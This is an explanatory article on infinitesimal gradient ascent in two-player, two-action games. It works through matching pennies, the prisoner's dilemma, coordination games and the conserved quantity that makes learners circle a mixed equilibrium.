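# Infinitesimal gradient ascent in two-player games: when it reaches a Nash equilibrium and when it cycles

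## Games, mixed strategies and learning by gradient ascent

Infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA) models two players who learn a game by playing it repeatedly. Each player keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that would raise its expected payoff at that moment, in steps so small that the motion becomes continuous. The model is part of the study of learning in games, which examines whether players who adapt to one another end up at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when each player has two actions, either their strategies reach a Nash equilibrium or they cycle forever while the average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium.

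The definition of an equilibrium doesn't cover how players reach one. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) point out that players in equilibrium hold exactly correct beliefs about each other's strategies, and ask how they could have acquired those beliefs. An obvious possibility is that they play many times and learn from the results. Whether this works depends on the game, the learning rule and the definition of success.

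### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins. The row player wins the other's penny if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. The table gives the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

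Any game with two players and two actions each can be written as such a table, or equivalently as two payoff matrices, R for the row player and C for the column player. For example, the entry r12 is the row player's payoff when it chooses its first action and the column player chooses its second.

A player who always shows heads soon loses every round, so it pays to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player chooses its actions; a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. With two actions a single number is enough. Let α be the probability that the row player chooses its first action (heads, here) and β the same for the column player. The strategy pair (α, β) is then a point in a square with sides of length one, and the corners of the square are the pairs of pure strategies. The row player's expected payoff weights each cell by its probability:

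V_r(α, β) = α[β·r11 + (1 − β)·r12] + (1 − α)[β·r21 + (1 − β)·r22]

The column player's payoff V_c has the same form, with the entries of C. In matching pennies, the formula simplifies to V_r = (2α − 1)(2β − 1), and V_c = −V_r.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. If β is above ½, the row player's best response is always heads; if β is below ½, it is always tails; if β is exactly ½, every strategy earns zero, so all of them are best responses. A pair (α, β) is a Nash equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other. In matching pennies, suppose β were above ½ at an equilibrium. The row player would have to play heads, and the column player would have to respond with tails, making β equal to 0, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out everything except α = β = ½, where both players earn zero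 on average. Neither player would lose anything by moving away from this equilibrium as long as the other stayed at ½.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) presents a theory of games in which players act independently and form no coalitions. Every such game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game (Singh and colleagues say "team" game), both players receive the same payoff in every cell. General-sum games have no restriction on the payoffs, so they include both of these types, but most of them mix conflict with agreement. For example, two people may want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a boxing match or a ballet. In a zero-sum game, each player's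 payoff is the same at every equilibrium, and the row player's equilibrium payoff is called the *value* of the game. In a general-sum game, payoffs can differ greatly between equilibria, so a proof that players earn "the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium" may not establish which equilibrium's payoffs they earn.

### One learner, then two

Gradient ascent searches for a maximum of a function f using only the slope at the current point. It moves from the current point z to z + η f′(z), where f′ is the slope and η, the step size, is a small positive number. A large η can overshoot and oscillate, while a very small one makes progress slow (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Agentic Markets*). As the step size shrinks towards zero, z follows the equation dz/dt = f′(z). The value f(z) then changes at the rate f′(z)·dz/dt = f′(z)², which is never negative, so f(z) never decreases. If f is strictly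 concave (shaped like a dome, with no straight stretches) and has a maximum, z converges to it. Arrow and Hurwicz (1957) start from this result in *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima*.

Suppose the row player in matching pennies learns this way against an opponent whose probability of heads is fixed at β = 0.7. The slope of V_r with respect to α is 4β − 2, which is 0.8 here. With a step size of 0.1, a player who starts at α = ½ adds 0.08 each round and reaches 0.98 after six rounds. The seventh step would take α to 1.06, which is not a valid probability, so the rule includes a projection that moves any strategy outside the valid range to the nearest valid point, here α = 1. The player stays there because α = 1 is its best response to this opponent.

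Things change when the column player learns too. The row player is still climbing V_r as a function of α, but β is moving, and the hill changes shape under the climber. The height now changes for two reasons:

dV_r/dt = (∂V_r/∂α)² + (∂V_r/∂β)(∂V_c/∂β)

The first term is the effect of the row player's own learning on its payoff, and it is never negative. The second is the effect of the column player's learning on that payoff, and it can have either sign. In a common-interest game V_c equals V_r, so the second term is also a square and the shared payoff never falls. In matching pennies V_c is −V_r, so the second term is minus a square and the sum is (4β − 2)² − (4α − 2)². At α = 0.5, β = 0.8 the row player's payoff is rising at a rate of 1.44. At α = 0.8, β = 0.5 it is falling at the same rate, even though the row player followed its gradient throughout the move from the first point to the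 second.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the payoff. Seung (2019), in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, considers two players, one moving x to lower a function S and the other moving y to raise it. If S = (x² − y²)/2, both x and y go to zero. If S = xy, every path that does not start at zero is a closed orbit. The two surfaces are identical apart from a rotation of 45 degrees, but with the first function each player's slope depends only on its own position, so its target is fixed, while with S = xy each player's slope equals the other's position. Matching pennies is like the second case because the row player's payoff is 4xy when positions are measured from the equilibrium, with x = α − ½ and y = β − ½.

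### What might converge

Two players who follow their gradients continuously in matching pennies, starting from α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, travel round a circle about the equilibrium and never get any closer to it. Eight equally spaced moments from one lap look like this:

| Moment | α | β | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
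| 4 | 0.71 | 0.29 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.18 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0** |

The strategies keep cycling, and the instantaneous payoffs swing between 0.18 and −0.18 twice per cycle. The average strategies, however, converge to the equilibrium, and the average payoff converges to the value of the game. Whether the players converge therefore depends on which of these four quantities is meant.

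*Last-iterate convergence* means that the strategies being played approach an equilibrium. *Time-average convergence* requires only that averages over time, of strategies or of payoffs, approach equilibrium values. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) uses "strong" for convergence of the strategies in use and "weak" for convergence of the average record of play. If the strategies converge, so do the payoffs, because they are continuous in the strategies, and so do the time averages of both. The averages can converge even when the strategies do not, as the table shows.

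Players' average strategies can form an equilibrium even when their average payoffs differ from the equilibrium payoffs. In a common-interest game where both players earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they differ, it is an equilibrium for each player to choose each action with probability ½, which gives both an expected payoff of ½. Suppose instead that both players alternate between the two actions but always choose different ones. Each player's average strategy is still ½, but neither ever earns anything. This happens because the expected payoff contains the product αβ, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. A theorem about average payoffs, such as the one for IGA, therefore needs its own proof.

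In games with many equilibria, averages can approach the *set* of equilibria without approaching any single member of it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies zero-sum games in which this is unavoidable under fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player always chooses its best response to the opponent's past frequencies. In one of Moon's constructions the row player has two actions, and playing one of them with any probability α between ¼ and ¾ is an equilibrium strategy. While the row player's average lies strictly inside that range, the column player's best reply is a "safe" column that pays the row player ¼ whichever action it plays. Whichever action has the higher payoff against the column player's past frequencies therefore stays ahead, and the row player repeats it until its average leaves the range.

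Regret measures one player's learning without reference to equilibrium. It is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds and what the player earned. If p_t(a) is the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, and a_t is the action the player took, then the regret after T rounds is R(T) = max_a Σ p_t(a) − Σ p_t(a_t). A no-regret rule drives the average R(T)/T to zero or below as T grows, even against an opponent who picks the payoffs to make the player's regret large. On the circle above, the row player averaged zero and would also have averaged zero by always showing heads or always showing tails, so its average regret vanishes even though its strategy keeps cycling. Bichler and colleagues note that when all players use no-regret rules, the record of joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This condition is looser than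 Nash equilibrium because it lets the players' actions be correlated, and it can even include actions that are always worse than some alternative.

### From fictitious play to electronic markets

In 1949 George Brown, at the RAND Corporation, suggested fictitious play as a way to solve zero-sum games. Past play gives a lower and an upper bound on the game's value. The lower bound is the payoff that the row player's average strategy guarantees, and the upper bound is the payoff from the row player's best single reply to the column player's average strategy. Brown conjectured that both bounds converge to the value, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved this for every finite two-person zero-sum game.

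Robinson's proof concerns averages and gives little information about how fast they converge. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap between the bounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Ties between best responses don't explain the slow rate, because none occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). For k = 8, their game has 76 actions per player, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

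The time averages of fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and several other classes, but Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the averages also cycle. Singh and colleagues' passing remark that the averages form a Nash equilibrium is therefore too broad.

Gradient processes have a separate history in economics. In *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1951) let one player move "uphill" on a payoff function while the other moved against the gradient. They had in mind a planned economy in which plant managers would expand an activity whenever its social value exceeded its cost, and price-setters would adjust prices according to excess demand. Nobody would need to know more than their own technology or market. They wrote that the "naive" method oscillates when the payoff is linear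 in both players' variables, and in their 1957 paper they credited Paul Samuelson with finding "constant amplitude oscillations rather than convergence" in the purely linear case. They then modified the payoff function so that it curved in one player's variables, which let them prove convergence from nearby starting points. Plain gradient ascent in a two-action game lacks this curvature because the expected payoff is linear in each player's own probability.

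Singh and colleagues, who approached the problem from computer science, expected software agents to trade for people in electronic marketplaces too fast and complex for the agents to fully calculate best responses. Learning theories of the time mostly assumed unlimited computation at every step, whereas gradient methods were already widely used in machine learning. The prediction about markets has held up. Bichler and colleagues describe learning algorithms that now set retail prices and bid in advertising auctions, and they warn that such algorithms may converge, cycle or behave chaotically. Singh and colleagues analyzed the smallest case, two players with two actions each, as a prerequisite for understanding gradient methods on richer strategies. In this case, the two players' strategies at any moment can be represented by a point in a square, and learning traces a path that one can draw.

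## The IGA equations and the three kinds of two-action game

The equations of IGA come straight from the payoff matrices. Grouping the terms of the row player's expected payoff gives

V_r(α, β) = uαβ + (r12 − r22)α + (r21 − r22)β + r22

where u = r11 + r22 − r12 − r21. The column player's payoff has the same form:

V_c(α, β) = u'αβ + (c12 − c22)α + (c21 − c22)β + c22

where u' = c11 + c22 − c12 − c21. Each player takes the slope of its own payoff with respect to its own probability and treats the other player's probability as fixed:

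∂V_r/∂α = uβ − (r22 − r12)

∂V_c/∂β = u'α − (c22 − c21)

The row player's gradient is the expected payoff of its first action minus that of its second, given the column player's current strategy. This difference is r12 − r22 if the column player always plays its second action (β = 0) and r11 − r21 if it always plays its first (β = 1). Subtracting the first value from the second gives u, which measures how strongly the row player's incentive depends on what the column player does. In matching pennies, u = 4 and u' = −4, so heads becomes more attractive to the row player as the column player shifts towards heads, and less attractive to the column player as the row player does.

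Neither player's gradient depends on that player's own probability, so a learner facing a fixed opponent moves steadily to its better action, as in the earlier example with β = 0.7, or doesn't move if both actions have the same payoff. *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) calls a learning rule "rational" if it ends at a best response whenever the other players settle on fixed strategies, and gradient ascent is rational in this sense.

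With a step size η, the strategies in round k + 1 are

α_{k+1} = α_k + η[uβ_k − (r22 − r12)]

β_{k+1} = β_k + η[u'α_k − (c22 − c21)]

and the projection then keeps both values between 0 and 1.

Singh and colleagues assume that both players know both payoff matrices and can see the mixed strategy that the opponent used in the previous round. But the row player's formula requires only two differences from its own matrix and the current value of β. β is the harder of these to obtain, because a player normally sees the opponent's action and not the probability of choosing it. Singh and colleagues note that one can define a stochastic version for players who see only actions. For example, if the column player has just chosen action j, the row player can use r1j − r2j in place of its gradient. This estimate can be too high or too low in a given round, but its average over the column player's random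 choices is exactly uβ − (r22 − r12).

To get from rounds to continuous motion, let each round take an amount of time η. The strategies then change by the gradient per unit of time, and as η tends to zero they follow

dα/dt = uβ − (r22 − r12)

dβ/dt = u'α − (c22 − c21)

These equations hold inside the square. If a player's strategy is at an edge and its gradient points outward, the strategy stays fixed until the gradient reverses. The other player's strategy can keep changing, so a path can move along an edge and later leave it.

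This rule makes the velocity jump at the edges, so the standard theorems about differential equations don't apply. In *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, Lahkar and Sandholm (2008) prove that a related process has exactly one path forward from every starting point. They study large populations whose members revise their choices, where the share of a population that plays an action corresponds to a player's probability of playing it. For two populations with two actions each, their process follows the same paths as IGA at half the speed, so their result also holds for IGA.

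### The centre and the eigenvalues

If neither u nor u' is zero, both gradients vanish at exactly one point, the centre:

α* = (c22 − c21)/u', β* = (r22 − r12)/u

The column player's payoffs determine α*, because α* is the row player's strategy that makes the column player indifferent between its two actions. Likewise, the row player's payoffs determine β*. Either number can be less than 0 or greater than 1, so the centre may lie outside the square. If it lies inside, both players are indifferent there, so every strategy is a best response and the centre is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

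Measured from the centre, with x = α − α* and y = β − β*, the equations lose their constants:

dx/dt = uy, dy/dt = u'x

The row player's speed depends only on the column player's displacement, and vice versa. A displacement that changes at a rate λ times itself grows or shrinks like e^(λt) without changing direction. It must satisfy uy = λx and u'x = λy, and multiplying these equations gives λ² = uu'. The possible values of λ, the eigenvalues of the system, are therefore ±√(uu'). If uu' is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so displacements grow in one direction and shrink in another. If uu' is negative, no real λ exists. Differentiating dx/dt = uy gives d²x/dt² = uu'x, which is the equation of a weight on a spring when uu' is negative, so x oscillates.

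| Sign of uu' | Eigenvalues | Motion if the square had no edges | Possible in zero-sum games | Possible in common-interest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | both zero | at least one strategy moves at a constant rate, which may be zero | yes | yes |
| Positive | one positive, one negative | towards the centre along one line, away from it along another | no | yes |
| Negative | imaginary | ellipses round the centre | yes | no |

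The last two columns follow from the payoffs. In a zero-sum game u' = −u, so uu' is −u² and cannot be positive. In a common-interest game u' = u, so uu' is u² and cannot be negative. Other general-sum games can fall in any row.

### The theorem and its cases

The theorem holds for every two-player game with two actions per player, and for every starting point. If both players follow IGA, their average payoffs converge to the expected payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, whether the strategy pair converges to an equilibrium or never converges.

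For each of the three rows of the table and each possible position of the square, Singh and colleagues follow the direction of motion through the four quadrants around the centre. The strategies can fail to converge only in cyclic games, where uu' is negative and the centre lies strictly inside the square. These games need a separate argument about averages.

The sign of uu' alone doesn't determine how many equilibria a game has. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, sort games by which action each player prefers against each of the opponent's actions. Without ties, these four preferences can combine in 16 ways. Twelve combinations give "dominance-solvable" games, which have a single pure equilibrium. Two give coordination or anticoordination games, which have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and the remaining two give cyclic games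 like matching pennies, which have only a mixed equilibrium. If the eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all 16 combinations are equally likely, so three quarters of games are dominance-solvable and one eighth are cyclic.

A game without ties is dominance-solvable if its centre lies outside the square or does not exist. If the centre lies inside the square, the game is a coordination or anticoordination game when uu' > 0 and a cyclic game when uu' < 0.

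### Why a limit must be a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the strategy pair converges to a point (α_c, β_c) that is not a Nash equilibrium. Then at least one player, say the row player, could earn more against β_c with a different strategy. The row player's payoff against β_c is linear in α, so its slope is nonzero and α_c is not at the end of [0, 1] where the payoff is highest. Say the slope is s > 0, so α_c < 1. As β(t) approaches β_c, the row player's gradient approaches s, so it eventually stays above s/2. From then on, α rises at a rate of at least s/2 whenever it is below 1, so it cannot converge to α_c, which contradicts the assumption.

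The proof depends on each player's payoff being linear in that player's own strategy, which means the gradient points toward any better strategy. If the payoff were curved, a learner could stop at a local maximum, where the gradient is zero, even though a better strategy existed elsewhere.

Lahkar and Sandholm prove the closely related result that, in games with any number of actions, the rest points of their process are exactly the Nash equilibria. Play that starts at an equilibrium therefore stays there, but play that starts nearby may move away.

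### Games in which one player never turns round

Suppose the row player's gradient never changes sign as β runs from 0 to 1. Then one of the row player's actions is at least as good as the other whatever the column player does. The row player's probability α can move in only one direction and must stay between 0 and 1, so it converges to some value α_∞.

The column player's gradient then converges too, to u'α_∞ − (c22 − c21). If this limit is positive or negative, β eventually moves steadily to 1 or 0, respectively, and stays there. If the limit is zero, either u' is zero and the gradient was always zero, so β never moved, or α approached α* from one side, so the gradient never changed sign and β moved in only one direction. In every case, the strategy pair converges to a Nash equilibrium.

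The same argument works with the players exchanged, and it covers every game in which uu' is zero. If u = 0, the row player's gradient is r12 − r22 at every point of the square, so its sign never changes.

It also covers every game whose centre lies outside the square. The row player's gradient is u(β − β*). If β* is above 1 or below 0, the gradient is either positive throughout the square or negative throughout it, so one of the row player's actions is *dominant*, meaning strictly better whatever the opponent does. Similarly, if α* is above 1 or below 0, the column player has a dominant action. The sign of uu' makes no difference. When uu' is negative, the path begins as part of an ellipse, but the player with the dominant action soon reaches an edge and stays there.

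If the centre lies exactly on an edge, a gradient can reach zero but cannot change sign, so the argument still holds. Play can then stop at one of many equilibria. For example, if the centre lies on the edge β = 0 but not in a corner, every point of that edge on one side of the centre is an equilibrium.

Singh and colleagues' lemma for uu' = 0 omits one case. They assume that a player with a constant gradient moves towards 0 or 1, and conclude that play ends in a corner, but the constant can be zero. This happens to the row player when r11 = r21 and r12 = r22, so that its choice never affects its own payoff. It then stays at its starting probability, say α = 0.4. The column player responds to 0.4 and usually ends at β = 0 or β = 1, which puts the pair on an edge of the square but not in a corner. If the column player is indifferent at α = 0.4, neither player moves. Bowling's proof of the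 lemma has the same gap. The theorem is still true, because all these resting points are Nash equilibria.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates (the first action here) or defects. A common choice of payoffs is:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here u = 3 + 1 − 0 − 5 = −1, and u' is also −1. The gradients are −1 − β for the row player and −1 − α for the column player, so the centre is (−1, −1), outside the square. The product uu' is 1, the same sign as in a coordination game, but both gradients lie between −2 and −1 everywhere in the square, so both players always move toward defection. Wherever they start, they stop cooperating within one unit of time, and play ends in mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

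Suppose both players begin by cooperating with probability 0.9, so each earns 2.89 on average. Both probabilities then follow 1.9e^(−t) − 1 and reach zero at t ≈ 0.64, when each player earns 1. The payoffs fall throughout, even though each player is climbing its own gradient. At the start, a player's own learning raises its payoff at a rate of 3.61, but the other player's learning lowers it at a rate of 5.89.

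### Saddles in coordination games

When uu' is positive and the centre lies strictly inside the square, neither player has a dominant action. Take the case where u and u' are both positive, so that each player is more inclined to its first action the more often the other plays its own first action. Two combinations of x and y separate the motion into a growing part and a shrinking part:

G = √u'·x + √u·y, D = √u'·x − √u·y

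Substituting the equations for dx/dt and dy/dt gives dG/dt = √(uu')·G and dD/dt = −√(uu')·D. So while the path is inside the square, G grows exponentially and keeps its sign, and D decays exponentially toward zero.

If G is positive at the start, x and y eventually both become positive. Both players then raise the probability of their first action until both probabilities reach 1, so play ends in the corner (1, 1). If G is negative at the start, play ends in (0, 0) for the same reason. The edges of the square don't interfere earlier, because while x and y have opposite signs, each player moves towards its own coordinate of the centre and so away from the edges.

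A *saddle* is a resting point that paths approach along one line and leave along another. If u and u' are both negative, renaming one player's actions makes both positive, and the same argument applies. In the original labels, play ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1). Chicken, Pangallo and colleagues' example of an anticoordination game, is one such game.

The starting points with G = 0 form a straight line through the centre, the *stable line* of the saddle. From these points, x and y shrink together in proportion to e^(−√(uu')t), so the strategy pair approaches the centre but never reaches it. These starts are the other exception to the published lemmas. Singh and colleagues' lemma for positive uu' puts the limit on the boundary of the square in every case, whereas Bowling's version allows for paths that run into the centre. These paths also satisfy the theorem, because the centre is a Nash equilibrium.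 They matter little in practice, because the line has no area, so a starting point drawn at random from the square lies on it with probability zero, and any small deviation from it grows exponentially.

The Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about boxing and ballet, is a game of this type. Let boxing be the first action. Both going to boxing gives payoffs of (2, 1), both going to the ballet gives (1, 2), and going to different places gives both players nothing. Then u = u' = 3, and the gradients are 3β − 1 for the row player and 3α − 2 for the column player. The centre is (2/3, 1/3), where each player chooses their favourite two thirds of the time. Because u and u' are equal, the condition G = 0 becomes x + y = 0, which is the line α + β = 1.

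| Start (α, β) | α + β | Limit | Final payoffs (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | (1, 1), both to boxing | 2, 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 | (1, 1), both to boxing | 2, 1 |
| (0.9, 0.05) | 0.95 | (0, 0), both to the ballet | 1, 2 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | (2/3, 1/3), the centre | 2/3, 2/3 |

From (0.9, 0.2), the column player mostly chooses ballet at first, so the row player's gradient is −0.4 and α starts to fall. The column player's gradient is 0.7, so β rises faster than α falls. When β passes 1/3, at t ≈ 0.22, the row player's gradient becomes positive and α starts to rise, having fallen only to about 0.86. α reaches 1 at t ≈ 0.60, and β reaches 1 at about t = 1. From (0.9, 0.05), α falls for long enough that the column player's gradient becomes negative and β starts to fall instead.

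Players who start closer to the line take longer to reach a corner. In this game the distance from the line grows like e^(3t) inside the square, so starting ten times closer delays the outcome by about 0.77 units of time. During the delay the players stay near the mixed equilibrium, where they fail to coordinate in five rounds out of nine and each earns 2/3, less than either would earn at its less preferred corner.

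### Convergence and good outcomes

In the Battle of the Sexes, the dividing line cuts the square in half, and both corners give the players a total payoff of 3. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) uses a less balanced coordination game, in which both players earn 1 if both choose the first action, 3 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Its gradients are 4β − 3 and 4α − 3, its centre is (3/4, 3/4), and under IGA the dividing line is α + β = 3/2. The region above this line is one eighth of the square, and starting points there lead to the equilibrium where each player earns 1. The rest lead to the equilibrium where each earns 3.

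Adding a bonus of 3 to each player's payoff whenever the *other* player chooses the first action turns the game into a version of the Stag Hunt. Each player now gets 4 if both choose the first action, and still gets 3 if both choose the second. If only one player chooses the first action, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The first action corresponds to hunting stag, which has the highest payoff but fails without a partner. The second corresponds to hunting hare, which has the same payoff whatever the other player does.

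The bonus doesn't change either gradient, because a player receives it whichever action it chooses itself. Every path through the square is the same as before, and seven eighths of the starting points still lead to (0, 0), but (0, 0) is now the worse of the two pure equilibria. Gradient ascent depends only on payoff differences between a player's own actions, so its paths can be the same whether or not the corner that attracts more starting points is best for both players. In both games that corner is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, where each player's action is the better reply to an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

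The size of the regions also depends on the learning rule. Under the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, an action's share grows at a rate proportional to that share and to the action's advantage over the average payoff. In a coordination game that pays 1 or 2 for matching, these dynamics make the boundary between the two regions a curve instead of a straight line, and *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions* (2014) derives its equation. The area on one side of the curve gives the share of starting points that lead to the equilibrium paying 2, which is about 74%, compared with 78% under IGA. Some starting points therefore lead to different equilibria under the two rules, even though both rules move towards better-paying actions.

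In the prisoner's dilemma, every path ends in mutual defection, wherever it starts. But each strategy is a single probability of cooperating, so a player cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) give each learner two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player has cooperated and one for cooperating after it has defected. In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger amount, b. With a single probability per player, this game has u = u' = 0 and a gradient of −c everywhere. With two, both components of a player's gradient contain the factor br − c, where r is how much more likely the opponent is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after it defects. If r is above c/b, the gradient points towards more cooperation.

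Whether cooperation survives then depends on how fast the members of the population learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with b equal to twice c, each following the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, they converged to unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they converged to a strategy that almost always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates about half the time after defection. At first, all the learners become less willing to cooperate after a defection. Once that willingness has collapsed, the slow learners are still likely to return cooperation. If enough of them remain, the others again gain by cooperating.

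## Why opposed incentives make the strategies circle

In a cyclic game, one player gains by matching the other's action and the other gains by avoiding a match. *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* (Echenique and Edlin, 2004) notes that, ties aside, every two-action game whose only equilibrium is mixed gives its players the same preferences as matching pennies once the actions are suitably renamed. Differences in the size of the payoffs stretch or shift the path through the square, but under IGA the strategies circle in every such game because one player keeps moving toward a match and the other keeps moving away from it.

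### The chase in matching pennies

The earlier pair of players start at α = 0.5 and β = 0.8. Measured from the centre, their strategies follow dx/dt = 4y and dy/dt = −4x, so each quarter of a lap takes π/8 ≈ 0.39 units of time.

The column player starts by showing heads with probability β = 0.8. The row player wants to match, so α rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during the first quarter-turn. Once α exceeds 0.5, the column player does better with tails, so β falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The row player wins on average throughout this quarter-turn.

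At (0.8, 0.5) the row player has no incentive to change α, because heads and tails have the same expected payoff when β is ½. The column player still gains by lowering β, because the row player shows heads four times in five. Once β falls below ½, the row player starts to lose on average and lowers α in response. The column player keeps lowering β until α returns to ½, by which point β is 0.2.

The row player is now back at its equilibrium strategy, but the column player shows tails four times in five, so α keeps falling, to 0.2. As the row player wins by matching on tails, the column player shifts back towards heads. In the last quarter-turn, β rises above ½ while the row player still mostly shows tails. The row player therefore loses and raises α back to 0.5. By then β is 0.8, so both strategies are back where the lap began.

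Each player's probability changes fastest as it passes through its equilibrium value of ½. The row player's speed is 4|y|, and |y| is largest, at 0.3, exactly when x is zero. The strategies would stop changing only if both probabilities were ½ at the same time, but whenever one is at ½, the other is as far from ½ as it ever gets.

### A quantity that never changes

For any cyclic game, define

H = |u'|x² + |u|y²

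Using dx/dt = uy and dy/dt = u'x, its rate of change is

dH/dt = 2|u'|x·uy + 2|u|y·u'x = 2xy(u|u'| + u'|u|)

Because u and u' have opposite signs, the two terms in the bracket cancel, so H keeps its starting value as long as the path stays away from the edges. H is zero only at the centre, so a path that starts anywhere else can never approach the equilibrium.

The points that share a value of H form an ellipse round the centre, with axes parallel to the sides of the square. Its half-width is √(H/|u'|) in the α direction and √(H/|u|) in the β direction. The width of the row player's swings therefore depends on how strongly the *column* player reacts, because a column player with a large |u'| turns the row player back sooner. In a zero-sum game |u| equals |u'|, so the ellipses are circles.

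Writing ω for √|uu'|, the motion along the ellipse is

x = √(H/|u'|) cos(ωt + φ), y = ∓√(H/|u|) sin(ωt + φ)

where φ depends on the starting point and the sign is minus if u is positive and plus if u is negative. One turn takes 2π/ω units of time whatever the size of the ellipse. In matching pennies this is 2π/4 ≈ 1.57, and doubling all the stakes would halve it.

The likeness to a weight on a frictionless spring is exact. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) matches one player's strategy to the weight's position, the other player's strategy to its momentum, and the squared distance from the equilibrium to the energy. The weight moves fastest through its resting point, as the row player does through ½, and without friction neither stops. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) also explains cycling in zero-sum games directly by a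 conserved quantity. In that paper, the players choose vectors with no bounds on their entries, and a change of coordinates reduces the payoff to a sum of products of two variables, one from each player.

The players don't need to adjust their probabilities directly for this to happen. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, let each player adjust the parameters of a smooth function whose output is its mixed strategy in a zero-sum game. They had in mind generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. With two actions, the slopes of these functions change how fast α and β move but not in which direction. If α changes at the rate a·uy and β at the rate b·u'x, where a depends only on α, b depends only on β and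 both are positive, then the quantity

|u'|∫(x/a)dx + |u|∫(y/b)dy

stays constant, by the same cancellation as before. The orbits are still closed, although they are no longer ellipses. Flokas and colleagues prove that play is typically periodic if both functions can reach the equilibrium probabilities from where they start. They also find a second way to fail: where a function is flat, its player's gradient vanishes, and play can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game.

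### Why nothing pulls the players inward

The equations for dx/dt and dy/dt correspond to the matrix

| | Effect of x | Effect of y |
|---|---|---|
| **on dx/dt** | 0 | u |
| **on dy/dt** | u' | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero because each player's payoff is linear in its own probability. The gradient a player follows therefore doesn't depend on how far its own probability is from the centre. Only a change in the other player's probability can reverse the player's direction.

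The sum of the diagonal entries is also the rate at which a small patch of starting points gains or loses area as it moves along the paths. Here the sum is zero, so the patch may change shape but its area stays the same. If the centre attracted every nearby path, the patch would have to shrink to a point. Therefore, no two-action game under IGA can have an attracting equilibrium inside the square.

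A small amount of curvature in the payoffs turns the circles into inward spirals. Suppose each player's payoff is reduced by k/2 times the square of that player's distance from the centre. This adds −kx to dx/dt and −ky to dy/dt, which puts −k in both diagonal positions of the matrix. The eigenvalues become −k ± iω, so the players still circle with the same period, but their distance from the centre shrinks like e^(−kt). In matching pennies with k = 1, a distance of 0.3 falls to about 0.06 in one lap. Arrow and Hurwicz added this kind of curvature to their payoff function to stop the oscillation.

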